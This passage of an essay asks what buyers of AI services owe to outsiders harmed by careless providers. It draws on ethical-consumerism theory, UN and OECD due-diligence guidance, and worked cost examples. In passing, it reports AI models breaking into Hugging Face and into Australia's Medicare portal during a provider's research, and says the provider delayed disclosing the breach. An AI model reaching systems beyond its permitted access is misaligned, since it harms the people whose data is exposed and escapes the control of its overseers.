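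Introducing a minimum wage weakened this behaviour. Consumers became about 11 percentage points less likely to buy from the more expensive firm under the lower minimum and 25 points less likely under the higher one, even after allowing for changes in prices and wages. Workers still gained, as the average wage offer rose from 3.51 to 4.72 under the lower minimum and from 3.74 to 6.92 under the higher one.

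So the worry about conscience is real, but in this market it wasn't a good argument against the rule. Danz and colleagues say in a plain-language summary, *How minimum wages and consumer preferences for fair treatment of workers interact*, that the balance depends on the specifics of the market. Their consumer had unusual power because she was the only customer of two firms, could see both wages, and couldn't be replaced. A health ministry choosing between two bidders is in a similar position, except that it can't directly see what each bidder spends on safety, while a subscriber has neither the power nor the information.

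The experimental law was also perfectly enforced, since no firm could pay less than the minimum. AI rules with small fines and an understaffed regulator might reassure buyers just as much while protecting outsiders much less. If buyers then became less conscientious because "there's a law now", the resulting harm could outweigh the good the rules did.

Removing the minimum wage had the reverse effect on consumers, who became 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to buy from the more expensive firm. Even so, where the minimum had been 6, the average wage offer fell by about half, from 6.69 to 3.20. If Congress overrides the state laws on AI safety, some buyers may start to take more care, as the Berlin consumers did, but that may not make up for the loss of those laws.

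## Whether buyers have the authority and knowledge to police providers

Suppose a bank threatens to cancel its contract with A's provider unless the provider starts testing its models, and the bank is big enough for the threat to work. Nobody elected the bank to set safety standards for the AI industry, and it may know too little to set good ones. Either problem could defeat the residual duty even if the bank's purchases make a large difference.

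### Hussain's charge of vigilantism

People who favour safety testing will probably approve of the bank's threat. But Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether buyers who may press companies to cut carbon emissions may also press pharmacies to stop stocking the morning-after pill, or Wal-Mart to stop selling books the buyers find offensive. A religious group could similarly demand an AI model that refuses to discuss contraception. Buyers can also push against safety, as the US Department of Defense did when it rejected Anthropic's limits on military use.

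Waheed Hussain, who defends buying on price and quality, argued in 2012 that using purchases to change other people's conduct can be a form of vigilantism. He cared about how social change is made as well as its results. If a rich man bribes officials to spend more on healthcare for the poor, the poor get better care, but everyone else loses their say in the decision.

Buying power is also very unequal. Matsuo (2023), in *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?*, recounts one of Hussain's examples. In 1975 Mexico voted for a United Nations resolution that called Zionism a form of racism, and American Jews responded with a large boycott of Mexico, then a popular holiday destination. Palestinians, who had far less money, could hardly have done the same to a government they disagreed with.

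Hussain concluded that buyers who want to change society should act as if they were preparing a law. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, set out his six conditions:

- The pressure does not deprive anyone of their basic liberties.
- It aims at significant progress on an agenda that rests on a reasonable view of the common good.
- The formal democratic process has not already addressed the issue.
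- The process that guides the pressure is suitably representative and deliberative.
- That process produces standards and arguments that could support future legislation.
- The whole effort aims to raise awareness and, if necessary, to get the issue onto the legislative agenda.

The bank could meet these conditions with some work. It could publish a draft testing standard, invite comments from providers, security researchers and consumer groups, and send the result to legislators. A freelance translator with a $20 subscription can't run a consultation like this herself, but she could join a campaign that runs one.

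Hussain's conditions cover only purchases meant to give someone else an incentive to behave differently. As Fink and Schubert note, he set aside people who only want to avoid taking part in wrongdoing themselves. The firm that buys B because it doesn't want to endanger strangers isn't trying to govern anyone, so it doesn't need to consult anyone. His objection is a problem for the bank's ultimatum, but it doesn't apply to the simplest version of the residual duty.

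### The exemption for buying on price and quality

Hussain excused ordinary shoppers from all six conditions. He thought their choices were essential to the enormous Pareto improvements that markets produce, and that these gains justified letting people shop without deliberating about the common good.

Fink and Schubert call this position incoherent. They find in it the premises that any practice that changes society significantly must meet the democratic conditions, and that any practice essential to large Pareto improvements is exempt from them. But buying on price and quality is essential to such improvements and also changes society significantly. Hussain himself says that it has produced new forms of work and even new cities. His premises therefore imply that ordinary shoppers both must meet the conditions and need not meet them.

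Hussain's focus on motives also has strange results. Suppose a campaigning customer puts so much pressure on a small supplier that its owner no longer dares to speak freely. On his view, the customer could escape the charge by buying purely for its own advantage, even if the effect on the owner was the same.

He could remove the contradiction, as Fink and Schubert suggest, by saying that practices that change society must meet the conditions unless they are essential to large Pareto improvements. But the exemption would then depend on what a purchase does instead of why someone makes it. That would make it hard to exempt buying A, which leaves outsiders $300,000 worse off in expected harm.

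Hussain's reason for the exemption was practical, since nobody could treat every purchase as a contribution to public deliberation and still do their shopping. That is a good reason to leave people alone about most of what they buy, but a weak one for excusing a firm that already knows a particular purchase will endanger strangers.

Fink and Schubert think Hussain's best argument would be about cartels. If enough buyers join a boycott, they may gain the power to hold sales below the efficient level, which is similar to Heath's worry about buyers who band together. Ten banks that jointly refused to deal with a provider might do this. But buyers who collude to get a discount do the same kind of damage, so the argument doesn't favour buying on price over buying on conscience.

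### When legislatures haven't acted, or have said no

MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they call market vigilantism, which includes paying extra for fair-trade coffee and threatening to buy elsewhere. According to Matsuo, they accuse Hussain of idealising formal politics. Companies already influence legislation through lobbying, donations and advertising, and organised buyers may be among the few groups able to counter this. This is plausible for AI, given how far providers' lobbying weakened the laws in California and New York.

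Hussain's conditions allow buyers to press providers on an issue that formal politics has yet to take up, and Matsuo says Hussain treated such campaigns as a kind of preliminary stage of democratic politics. In a state with no AI law, the bank may demand testing if it meets Hussain's other conditions.

The case is harder when elected officials have considered a rule and rejected it. California's governor vetoed a bill requiring annual audits in 2024, and the law that followed requires none. Hussain's third condition seems to require the bank to stop asking for audits, because the democratic process has addressed them. MacDonald and Barry reply that there is no clear point at which legislators have finished with a complicated issue. They add that buyers who ask for more than the legal minimum aren't overturning the law. California didn't forbid audits, and a provider that dislikes the bank's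 terms is free to sell to someone else.

Brian Berkey, another of Hussain's critics, argues that some good changes shouldn't become law. In an example that Matsuo reports, people may campaign against a company's sexist advertisements while opposing a legal ban, which could restrict free expression. Berkey thinks democratic politics includes public debate that changes informal norms, so a campaign can be democratic without seeking a law. On this view, the bank could publish its reasons for wanting audits and answer its critics without also campaigning for a law. Berkey thinks buyers can help settle important moral questions, though he doesn't want to leave those questions to markets.

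The critics are right about most buyers, but Hussain's worry still applies when a few customers supply most of a provider's income. If five banks and two ministries supplied 80% of it, their request for an audit would work much like a law, and voters could not remove the banks. Those buyers should at least find out why the legislature rejected an audit requirement. If it thought inspectors would cost too much, a bank that pays for the audit itself does not contradict that judgment. If it thought audits would leak instructions for making a pathogen, the bank should be able to answer that concern.

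Matsuo would replace Hussain's conditions with looser ones. Under these, buyers should respect basic liberties, keep any damage proportionate, publish accurate information about their aims, and hold back if they can't find reliable grounds for acting. These conditions seem closer to what a bank owes the public than a duty to draft legislation does.

Fink and Schubert's position resembles the argument for the buyer's permission. They think the state has the first responsibility for protecting people from the effects of economic change, for example through unemployment insurance, and that buyers become responsible only where the state fails. If some of the provider's engineers lost their jobs because of the bank's threat, the bank could rely on the state to look after them only if there were a decent welfare system. The same reasoning applies to the people model A endangers.

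### When the people at risk live abroad

Hussain also held that buyers who try to change practices in another community must respect that community's democratic institutions. Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, explains that under this rule British shoppers could not insist on British labour standards in Philippine factories, only on standards that the Philippines or an international body had set democratically.

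Whatever its merits for factories, the rule that buyers should defer to the government overseeing the provider fits AI badly. Philippine workers can vote for the government that regulates their employers, but Australians had no vote for the officials who oversaw OpenAI when its model got into their Medicare portal. If an Australian hospital had to defer to the US Congress before demanding safer research, the people at risk would be deferring to a legislature that represents the people creating the risk. Deferring to the institutions of the people at risk would be more democratic.

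There are still limits to what rich buyers may demand. A clinic in Nairobi might reasonably prefer a cheap, slightly riskier model to one it can't afford, and a boycott by European banks might take the cheap one off the market. Hassoun accepts that poor people have little influence over global markets, but points out that they are just as exposed to the choices of rich buyers who shop on price or follow fashion. The banks should therefore consider the clinic's interests when deciding what to demand, but those interests don't make it more respectful to ignore safety.

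Hussain asked more of buyers in global markets than his charge of vigilantism suggests. In another paper, quoted in *Consumer Responsibility and Obscurity* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2017), he wrote that consumers collectively have "a genuine moral duty" to keep watch on the world economy and buy accordingly. He thought they should help fill the gap while international bodies lack the power to enforce their standards.

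Hassoun would let people buy more or less as they like under just institutions, as long as they follow the rules. Where just institutions are missing, she allows buyers to pursue change without democratic approval, but only if the change really is for the better, even if they sincerely believe it is. On this view, the bank's authority depends partly on whether it knows what would make things better.

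### What prices leave unsaid

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek described how markets handle knowledge. If someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises and people everywhere use less of it, without needing to know why. They respond only to the price, which reflects facts that no planner could have collected.

Herzog (2020) argues in *The epistemic division of labour in markets* that buyers can rely on prices only because other institutions supply the information that prices omit. Someone buying yoghurt in a well-regulated country knows almost nothing about the dairy, but she can still choose by flavour and price because inspectors check its hygiene, and courts and a free press monitor the inspectors. Herzog uses the term "epistemic infrastructure" for the institutions that hold and check knowledge on other people's behalf.

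In global markets this infrastructure has many gaps. In 2014 customers of the clothing chain Primark found messages about sweatshop conditions stitched into their clothes. The messages may have been a hoax by activists, but Herzog thinks they gave shoppers information they couldn't get from the price tag.

She connects this to responsibility through an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man moving his arm up and down is pumping poisoned water into a house. If he knows only that he is moving his arm, he doesn't know what he is doing in the sense that matters. A buyer who knows only that A costs $200,000 less than B may be in a similar position.

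Herzog thinks people have a duty to find out whether they are about to harm someone, but doubts that they can fulfil it individually. Most would be overwhelmed, and it would be wasteful for a million people to investigate the same factory when one of them could share the results. She concludes that the duty largely becomes a duty to help build better institutions.

### Tainted products and bad maps

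Kingston (2020), in *Shopping with a Conscience?*, is more pessimistic about conscientious shopping. Kingston calls a product "morally tainted" if it has a close link to something so bad that everyone connected with it needs an excuse, a justification or a remedy. For example, a phone might contain gold that armed men stole from a miner in Congo. Buyers would struggle to identify an ethical phone, since the iPhone 6 alone had 785 suppliers in 31 countries. Avoiding a tainted product can also make things worse. When manufacturers shunned minerals from Congo's conflict areas, some militias that had lived by taxing miners began to raid farming villages.

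Kingston compares the shopper to a team leader who has to cross a minefield with an unreliable map. The leader can keep using the map and try to improve it, ignore it, leave the mines to a better-equipped team, or avoid the field. Most defenders of ethical shopping, including MacDonald and Barry, assume the leader should keep using the map. Kingston suggests ignoring the map and supporting the better-equipped team. The shopper would buy whatever is cheapest and give the money and time saved to people who can deal with the problem directly, such as groups campaigning for workers' rights.

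For the firm, this would mean buying A and donating $200,000 to a campaign for testing laws. If the firm knows that A will hurt people, it still faces the objection that paying for a pedestrian crossing doesn't entitle anyone to run over a pedestrian. Kingston's argument is meant for buyers who don't know whether a product will hurt people, and it is much stronger for them.

Buyers of AI may be better able to judge their suppliers than Kingston's shopper is. A household buys hundreds of products that involve thousands of suppliers, whereas a firm that needs an AI model chooses among a handful of providers and may sign one contract a year. It can spend a week on the decision. Kingston accepts that the argument is weaker when the wrongdoing is close to the buyer, as when a company misbehaves in the country where it has its headquarters.

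But a frontier model is harder for outsiders to investigate than a shirt. Facts about a shirt are scattered across several countries, but a determined journalist can visit the factory, whereas a single company holds the facts about a frontier model and keeps them private. Even the company doesn't know some of the most important ones, such as how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

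### What a buyer can learn about a provider

A conscientious buyer will probably start with system cards, the documents in which providers describe a new model's tests and known weaknesses. These can be long and frank, but the provider chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish. If one provider reports that its model resisted 97% of attempts to misuse it, and a rival reports 94% on different attempts, the buyer can't tell which model is safer. A card also describes the product on sale, and may include little or nothing about what the company does with models it hasn't released.

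Government evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have expertise no ordinary buyer can match, and they publish some of their findings. But they don't give each provider a grade to display, as food inspectors in some cities do with restaurants. Buyers also can't see everything that governments learn. The American framework for testing models is secret, and New York will keep incident reports out of its public records.

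Independent ratings may be more convenient because they reduce all this to a score, but Kingston's evidence about ethical shopping guides is a reason to check how ratings are produced. Such guides have to rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Ethical Consumer, a British guide, marked companies down on human rights simply for doing business in China, Israel or Russia. Guides that can afford serious research often take money from the brands they recommend. Some evidence even suggests that, before 2002, chemical manufacturers that had joined their industry's "Responsible Care" scheme were more likely to be heavy polluters than those that hadn't.

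Raters of AI providers face some of the same problems. Suppose provider A publishes an 80-page safety plan but skips the safety tests, while provider B runs the tests but publishes only four pages. A rating based on published plans will rank A first, and one based on test results will rank B first. Because the ratings measure different things, a buyer who averages them will learn very little.

Agreement among sources can also mislead buyers. If a provider states in its system card that it tested its model for six weeks, a rater may give points for this and a newspaper may repeat the rating. The buyer then has three sources, but all of them rely on the provider's unchecked statement. An account from an evaluator who had watched the tests would be stronger evidence than all three together.

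Buyers can miss important facts about a provider even when they read carefully. A hospital that investigated OpenAI in August 2026 could have read the company's own account of its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but it had no way to learn about the Medicare breach, because OpenAI hadn't yet told even the Australian government. The hospital most needed to know how much harm its contract would add, and it couldn't have found that in any of the usual documents because nobody has the figure.

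### How much inquiry ignorance calls for

Endörfer and Larue would hold buyers responsible for what they should know as well as what they do know, so a buyer can't excuse a purchase by refusing to investigate. A critic could reply that investigating achieves little when only a regulator can make a provider open its files. Invented figures help show when each side is right.

Suppose again that if A's provider skipped its tests, buying A does $300,000 of harm to outsiders and has no other effect on them. The firm thinks there is a 25% chance that the provider skipped its tests and a 75% chance that A is as safe as B. The expected harm from buying A is then $75,000, which is less than the $200,000 saving, so Heath's rule permits the purchase. A consultant offers to investigate for $10,000. If the consultant finds that the provider skipped its tests, the firm will switch to B, preventing $300,000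 of harm at a cost of $200,000, an overall gain of $100,000.

| Chance that the consultant detects skipped tests | Expected gain | Expected gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $25,000 | +$15,000 |
| 50% | $12,500 | +$2,500 |
| 10% | $2,500 | −$7,500 |

If providers' records are open, the firm should pay for the investigation. If they are closed and the consultant can do little more than read the system card again, the money is wasted. (The firm itself can only lose by looking, of course, since it pays the fee and may then have to pay for B.)

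The research can become worthwhile when firms share it. If a hundred firms in the same position hired one consultant between them, even a 10% chance of success would bring an expected gain of $250,000 for a fee of $10,000, or $100 per firm. This is Herzog's point about waste, and it suggests that a trade association could do a good deal of useful research that would be pointless for its members to do separately.

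Emailing a provider a question about its testing takes even less effort. Suppose that careful providers answer 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. If 100 of 400 providers are careless, 70 careless providers and 30 careful ones won't answer, so a provider that doesn't answer has a 70% chance of being careless. If A's provider doesn't answer, the expected harm from buying A rises from $75,000 to $210,000, just above the saving, and the firm should buy B.

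Buyers can treat a provider's silence as a bad sign only if careful providers answer their questions. A bank that spends $50 million a year can expect a reply, and can make disclosure a term of the contract. A subscriber will get a reply from a chatbot whatever the company's safety record, so she can't infer anything from the lack of a real answer. Large buyers can therefore compel disclosure themselves, but most buyers depend almost entirely on a regulator to do it.

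Regulators also have advantages over the bank. The EU's AI Office can check a provider's answer against internal documents, whereas the bank may have to take it on trust. The bank may also have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which would prevent it from using what it discovers to protect others. The AI Office can also ask every provider the same questions, which makes their answers comparable.

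The appeal to regulators is limited because a power to compel disclosure protects people only if officials use it. If they don't ask, or ask and then do nothing, the buyer has no reason to feel reassured by their power. She still has a reason to want them to use it, and even a subscriber can act on Herzog's duty to improve the institutions without knowing what goes on inside a provider.

Buyers who try to do the regulator's job can also do harm by punishing honesty. If customers had left OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in for a rival that was hiding something worse, providers would have learned to publish less. A sensible buyer would treat a frank report of an accident more leniently than a suspicious absence of accidents, but it is hard to know how much more. A legal duty to report incidents eases this problem, because a provider that stays silent about an incident is then breaking the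 law and can't so easily pass as safe.

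## What buyers could owe, by size, knowledge and alternatives

If buyers owe anything beyond obeying the law, what they owe should depend on what they can do. A subscriber who can't make a provider open its files can still write to her representative, and a bank can do much more. Two international bodies have tried to work out what companies owe, and their answers are more practical than most of the philosophy.

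### A responsibility that doesn't wait for the state

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), developed by the political scientist John Ruggie, divide the work of protecting people from harmful business conduct between states and companies. States must protect people against abuses by companies and others. Companies must respect human rights, which means not infringing them and dealing with any harm they are involved in. Victims must have access to a remedy.

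This looks like a division of moral labour between States and companies, though neither side's share depends on the other's. Under Principle 11, a company's responsibility "exists independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. A pilot and an air traffic controller share the job of preventing collisions in a similar way. The pilot may rely on the controller's instructions but must still avoid other planes when the controller is absent.

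Under Principle 11, a company also can't offset a failure to respect human rights by supporting them elsewhere. The firm choosing between models A and B therefore couldn't buy A and make up for it by giving the $200,000 to a campaign for testing laws.

The principles aren't law, and the Human Rights Council's endorsement doesn't prove them right. A defender of the buyer's permission could argue that a company's share of the moral labour should shrink when the regulator is competent. In practice it does, because a company with well-supervised suppliers will find less harm to deal with.

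Principle 13 distinguishes three ways of being involved in harm, and Principle 19 explains how a company should respond to each:

- **Causing it.** The company must stop. If the firm's customer-service agent publishes a stranger's medical details, the firm has caused the harm.
- **Contributing to it.** The company must stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other party's conduct, to reduce the harm that remains. A bank might contribute by insisting that a provider deliver a new model before the tests are finished.
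- **Having a direct link to it.** A company may have contributed nothing and still be linked to harm through a supplier. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives the example of a developer of skin-cancer software that buys labelled images from another company. That company's workers suffer from looking at graphic pictures all day and get no support. The developer should press its supplier to improve.

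OpenAI's customers may not have had even a direct link to the Medicare breach. A hospital that used ChatGPT to draft appointment letters had a business relationship with OpenAI, but the breach came from OpenAI's own research, not from anything the hospital had bought. On a strict reading of Principle 13, the hospital had no responsibility for it. This gap is awkward because regulators also do least about providers' internal research.

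If a company is only linked to harm, its response should depend on how much leverage it has, how badly it needs the supplier, how severe the harm is and whether leaving would hurt people. Severity covers how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. A company without leverage should try to get some, for instance by joining with other customers, and should consider leaving if it can't. It may stay longer if the supplier provides something essential that it can't reasonably get elsewhere. But the worse the harm, the sooner the company needs to see improvement, and while it stays it must be able to show what it is doing about the problem.

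Ruggie didn't want leverage alone to create a responsibility, because he thought this would assume that "can implies ought" and make companies answerable for harms in which they had no part. Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, replies that leverage creates a responsibility under four conditions. The company must have a morally significant connection to the victim or the wrongdoer, it must be able to make a difference, the burden on it must be modest, and the threat to human rights must be substantial.

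A bank that pays A's provider $50 million a year could meet all four conditions even if its own use of A is safe. Wood therefore gives customers a reason, missing from Heath's theory, to act against harm that their purchases don't increase. Ruggie also feared that such a rule would invite political interference and manipulation. Wood's conditions reduce that danger but don't remove it, because people will disagree about which costs are modest and which threats are substantial.

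A standard based on human rights also leaves out some of the harm in the invented case. It would cover a death or a leak of medical records, but probably not a loss of three cents to each of ten million people, though Heath would count that loss.

### What the OECD asks of firms that use AI

In January 2026 the OECD approved its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies similar ideas to companies that build AI and companies that use it. The guidance is voluntary. It recommends that a firm using AI start by listing all its uses and deciding which are risky, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets a loan or running critical infrastructure. If a use carries little risk, the firm may need to do nothing more.

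For risky uses, the firm should ask the provider which standards it follows, what serious risks it has found, how it ranked them, what it has done about them and when, and whether it helps people who are harmed. If the provider won't say, the firm can turn to academic studies, reports by campaign groups or safety ratings, but it should keep asking. It could also run its own tests of the system where feasible.

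Sorting risks by use makes sense for hiring software but is less suitable for frontier AI. A firm that uses a model to correct the grammar in its newsletters would rate its own use as harmless and investigate no further. Its provider might still be running dangerous experiments, which the firm would not discover by assessing its own use.

The OECD's idea of "control points" partly makes up for this. These are companies that do business with very many others and are, or soon will be, subject to audits and regulation. Developers of large AI models may qualify. A customer can check whether such a company is examining its own risks instead of investigating every risk separately. This is easier, but it provides only "some comfort".

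The OECD regards leaving a supplier as a last resort, and warns that developers of general-purpose AI may be "difficult or impossible to disengage from" because there are so few. A firm that can't leave should record the problem internally, keep watching the supplier and reconsider when circumstances change. But a firm that can't give up AI may still be able to switch providers, as the firm choosing between A and B can for $200,000.

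OECD Watch, which campaigned for stronger guidance, was disappointed that the final text doesn't identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD chose not to list the risks so that the guidance wouldn't go out of date. This is reasonable for a large company with its own experts, but a firm with forty employees might have preferred a list.

### Six acts in order of cost

The table lists six acts that the residual duty could require, roughly from least to most demanding. Friedman would leave all of them optional, so the table names him only where it names no one else.

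| Act | Who expects it | Who would leave it optional |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not lobbying against sound rules | Heath, Rawls, the United Nations | Friedman, if the lobbying is honest |
| 2. Supporting better rules | Rawls, if the cost isn't too great | Heath, except perhaps for firms that plead competitive pressure |
| 3. Asking the provider for safety evidence | The OECD; Endörfer and Larue | Herzog, for individuals who would learn little |
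| 4. Writing safety terms into contracts | Wood and the OECD, for buyers with leverage | Ruggie, if the buyer has no link to the harm |
| 5. Accepting a modest price or delay for a safer provider | Heath, if the harm avoided is greater than the cost | Hussain, for ordinary shopping on price and quality |
| 6. Refusing to buy | Ripstein, if the buyer's own use would wrongly injure people | The OECD, until other measures have failed |

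Even someone who accepts the buyer's permission should accept the first act, because the permission depends on regulators doing their job, and a buyer who helps to stop them removes its own justification. Kingston quotes the philosopher Wayne Norman on managers who say they have done nothing wrong because they obeyed every law. Norman thinks a compelling reply is that they spent money on keeping those laws weak.

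A buyer is free to tell legislators that a rule is badly drafted, which is why the word "sound" matters. It can check its own motives by asking whether it would still object if the rule cost it nothing. A firm whose trade association lobbies against testing pays for that lobbying even if it does none itself, and it could send the association a letter of protest at almost no cost.

Rawls's natural duty of justice covers the second act, since buyers can help create the missing rules. Heath's rules forbid firms to oppose good regulation but don't require them to campaign for it. This difference matters less for a firm that wants to be excused because of competition. On Kingston's reading of Heath, such a firm must have taken reasonable steps to get its industry to regulate itself, or at least not have undermined attempts at regulation.

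Questions to a provider have more force as contract terms. A bank could require the provider to report serious incidents within 72 hours and admit an outside auditor every year. The OECD also suggests offering long contracts to suppliers that behave well. A long contract may appeal to a provider that has to plan its data centres years ahead, and offering one means the bank doesn't have to rely on threats alone. But the terms will achieve little if the provider knows the bank would never enforce them.

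Waiting can be cheaper than paying. Suppose A is ready now, a tested rival will be ready in three months at the same price, and the firm loses $15,000 for each month without a model. Waiting would cost $45,000. Using A for those three months would add $75,000 of expected harm, a quarter of the yearly $300,000, so under Heath's rule the firm should wait.

Which of these steps is easiest depends on the buyer. A bank's lawyers can add a clause to a contract in an afternoon, while a freelance translator can't change her provider's terms. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes would lose almost nothing by refusing to buy it, but a hospital that relies on a model to read scans could miss tumours without it. The United Nations principles require companies to consider such effects before they leave a supplier.

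### Buying as a signal to other buyers

One buyer's refusal may achieve little, and this is where most arguments for conscientious shopping run into trouble. Lawford-Smith, in *Unethical Consumption & Obligations to Signal*, accepts the difficulty. Many purchases violate nobody's rights, so there is no simple duty never to buy goods made unethically. Some other ground is needed, and the familiar candidates all have problems:

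- Consumers might be the right people to repair harm that they jointly cause, as citizens are when a state pays for its past injustices. But a state can tax its citizens, and no institution has that kind of authority over consumers.
- They might owe something because they benefit from injustice. It is hard to say what they should be compared with, though, since some sweatshop workers would be worse off without the sweatshop.
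- They might be complicit. This treats the company as the main culprit and the customer as an accomplice, when companies produce as they do because customers are willing to buy.
- They might be wrong to risk other people's basic interests for the sake of luxuries. Philosophers haven't developed this idea very far. It may fit AI better than clothing, because so much of the possible harm from AI is still only a risk.

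Lawford-Smith doesn't think these problems are fatal, but prefers an argument about acting together. Consumers can achieve some important things only as a group. Each may do nothing because she believes nobody else would join in, and her inaction gives the others a reason to believe the same of her. She can remove that reason by showing that she would act if enough others did, so she should show this even if nobody else has, and even if her own purchase makes no difference to the harm. Once a group exists that can act, it has a duty to do so.

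A signal has to be believable. A stranger's T-shirt promising to cut her emissions is less impressive once we learn that activists are handing the shirts out free. Lawford-Smith concludes that the best signal is often to buy the ethical product publicly, at some sacrifice. Having lunch at a vegan café is much stronger evidence of a person's commitment in a city with only one such café than in a city full of them.

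Buyers of AI have to make their choices visible. Nobody notices when a subscriber changes chatbots, so she has to tell people why she did it. The firm could announce that it is paying $200,000 more for B because A's provider skipped its tests. Other customers would then have reason to believe the firm was serious, and A's provider would learn why it had lost the contract.

If the harm prevented by paying extra for B doesn't justify asking buyers to do so, can the signal it sends justify asking the same amount? On Jan Narveson's view, people have a fixed budget for doing good, so the purpose makes no difference. Lawford-Smith follows Robert Goodin, who weighs the sacrifice against the good at stake. A group can do far more than a single purchase, so a step towards forming one can justify a larger sacrifice.

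Suppose, for example, that other buyers take up half of what the firm gives up, so that its $200,000 prevents only $150,000 of harm, a shortfall of $50,000. Suppose also that A has 10,000 customers like the firm, and that testing would cost $10 million a year and remove the extra $300,000 of harm from every contract. If the customers jointly persuaded the provider to test, the gain would be almost $3 billion a year. The firm's announcement would make up the $50,000 shortfall if it raised the chance of the customers persuading the provider by about one in 60,000.

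With so much at stake, however, this reasoning would justify almost any gesture. An open letter that cost $500 might do as much good as the switch, and nobody can measure a chance as small as one in 60,000. Lawford-Smith also has little evidence that signals spread exponentially. Her examples include the Ice Bucket Challenge, which raised over $41 million for research into a nerve disease, but most campaigns don't go viral and we never hear of them. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that people respond to what they expect of others, including the experiment with measles vaccines.

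### Shared costs and competitive disadvantage

A duty that ruins conscientious firms would leave the market to careless ones. The struggling firm, with a profit of $150,000 a year, couldn't survive paying $200,000 more for B, but it might be able to pay if others did too. If spreading the cost of B's safety programme over more customers cut the extra price to $50,000, the firm would still make $100,000, and rivals that also bought B would have no advantage over it.

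In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a working group of experts recommends this kind of cooperation because many companies buy AI from the same developers, so they can share what they learn and put more pressure on a developer together than alone. The experts were mainly concerned with AI built for a single task, but the argument is stronger for frontier models because so few companies provide them.

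Clothing companies did something similar under the Bangladesh Accord, in which international brands and local factories shared the cost of making buildings safer. Kingston reports that it covered 1,600 factories with 2.5 million workers. Its engineers found about 132,000 safety problems, and the factories had corrected about 97,000 of them by 2018. Kingston thinks the scheme was promising partly because it dealt with one kind of problem in one country, whereas schemes that tried to monitor everything had often failed. He concludes that brands have a duty to join such schemes, or at least not to obstruct them.

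Buyers of AI could start with an equally narrow demand, such as outside testing of every new model before release. An inspector can check whether somebody ran a test much more easily than whether a provider is "responsible". The comparison with buildings is slightly too favourable to AI, since engineers understand why buildings fall down much better than anyone understands why models misbehave.

Joint action carries a legal risk because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The OECD advises firms to consult the authorities and be open about what they are doing. Openness would also help with Heath's worry about buyers who band together to force down prices. A group that publishes its safety demands and lets each member negotiate its own price is much less likely to be a disguised cartel.

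A firm that has no scheme to join can still try to start one. If other firms refuse, it has a better excuse for buying A than a firm that never asked.

### Three buyers

Suppose a subscriber can choose between a careless provider and a careful one that costs $60 more a year, and that buying from the careless one adds $90 of expected harm to other people. The proportions are the same as in the firm's choice between A and B. If she knows these figures, she should pay the $60, and she can't use competitive pressure as an excuse, as a firm might.

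She is also the buyer least likely to know the figures. She would probably learn little from an evening of reading system cards, and the United Nations and OECD standards don't cover her because they apply to businesses. Until she comes across decent evidence against a provider, such as a regulator's finding that it hid an incident, she may reasonably choose on price and quality. She should still be careful about what she lets an AI agent do for her, since she can control that. She could also email her representative, which takes ten minutes.

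A mid-sized firm can ask providers questions and may get some answers. If it knows about the $300,000 and can afford B, it should buy B. But suppose most of its customers speak Hungarian, B handles Hungarian badly, and replacing the model with staff would cost $400,000 a year. The firm's relationship with A's provider is then close to what the United Nations calls "crucial". The firm may use A for now, but it has to reduce the harm. It should pay for human review of A's actions if the review prevents more harm than it costs, and it should compensate people its agent injures. It should also press A's provider, preferably alongside other customers, to run the tests, and it should reconsider B when the contract is up for renewal.

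"No reasonable alternative" can't simply mean that every alternative costs more. If A were likely to kill somebody, the firm would have to hire the staff, or do without the service if it couldn't afford them.

A government department has the least excuse. Under Principle 5, a state keeps its human rights obligations when it pays a company to deliver a public service, and it must supervise the company properly. Under Principle 6, states should also use their purchasing to promote respect for human rights. The United Nations experts see a further need for care because people usually can't walk away from a public service as they can from a business.

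A department may also be able to change the provider's behaviour. Suppose a health ministry offers A's provider a contract worth $50 million a year on condition that it runs the missing tests, which cost $10 million. If the contract would bring in more than $10 million in profit, the provider is better off running the tests than losing the contract. The ministry could achieve more this way than a thousand subscribers could by cancelling, and the tests would also protect the people affected by every other customer's use of A.

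Large buyers can lack the competence to assess what they buy. The Danish town of Helsingør bought Google's Chromebooks and software for all its primary schools, and in 2022 the country's data protection authority suspended their use because of the risk that personal data would pass to Google. A ministry needs staff who can read a safety report, and it may have to pay for an outside expert.

A very large private firm has similar bargaining power but no public mandate. If it uses a large contract to set standards for the whole industry, Hussain's conditions become relevant, and the firm should at least publish its demands and listen to objections.

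The table gives the verdict for each buyer, assuming that the safer product costs each of them less than the harm it would prevent.

| | Subscriber | Mid-sized firm | Ministry or very large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can find out | Published ratings and news | Some answers from providers | Audit results, if the contract requires them |
| May it buy the careless product if it knows the harm? | No | Only if it has no reasonable alternative or has an excuse, and it reduces the harm | Only if the provider agrees to test before the product is used |
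| And if it doesn't know? | Yes, until it meets good evidence | Yes, after asking and checking what it reasonably can | No, if it could have required the evidence |
| What else it should do | Support better rules | Join with other customers | Set safety terms and publish them |

If A's provider refuses the ministry's terms, the ministry should buy B. The choice is hardest if B can't do the job, because patients may die while the ministry waits for a safer model. The ministry would then have to weigh the danger to those patients against the danger A poses to strangers, and it should publish its reasoning so that people in both groups can challenge it.
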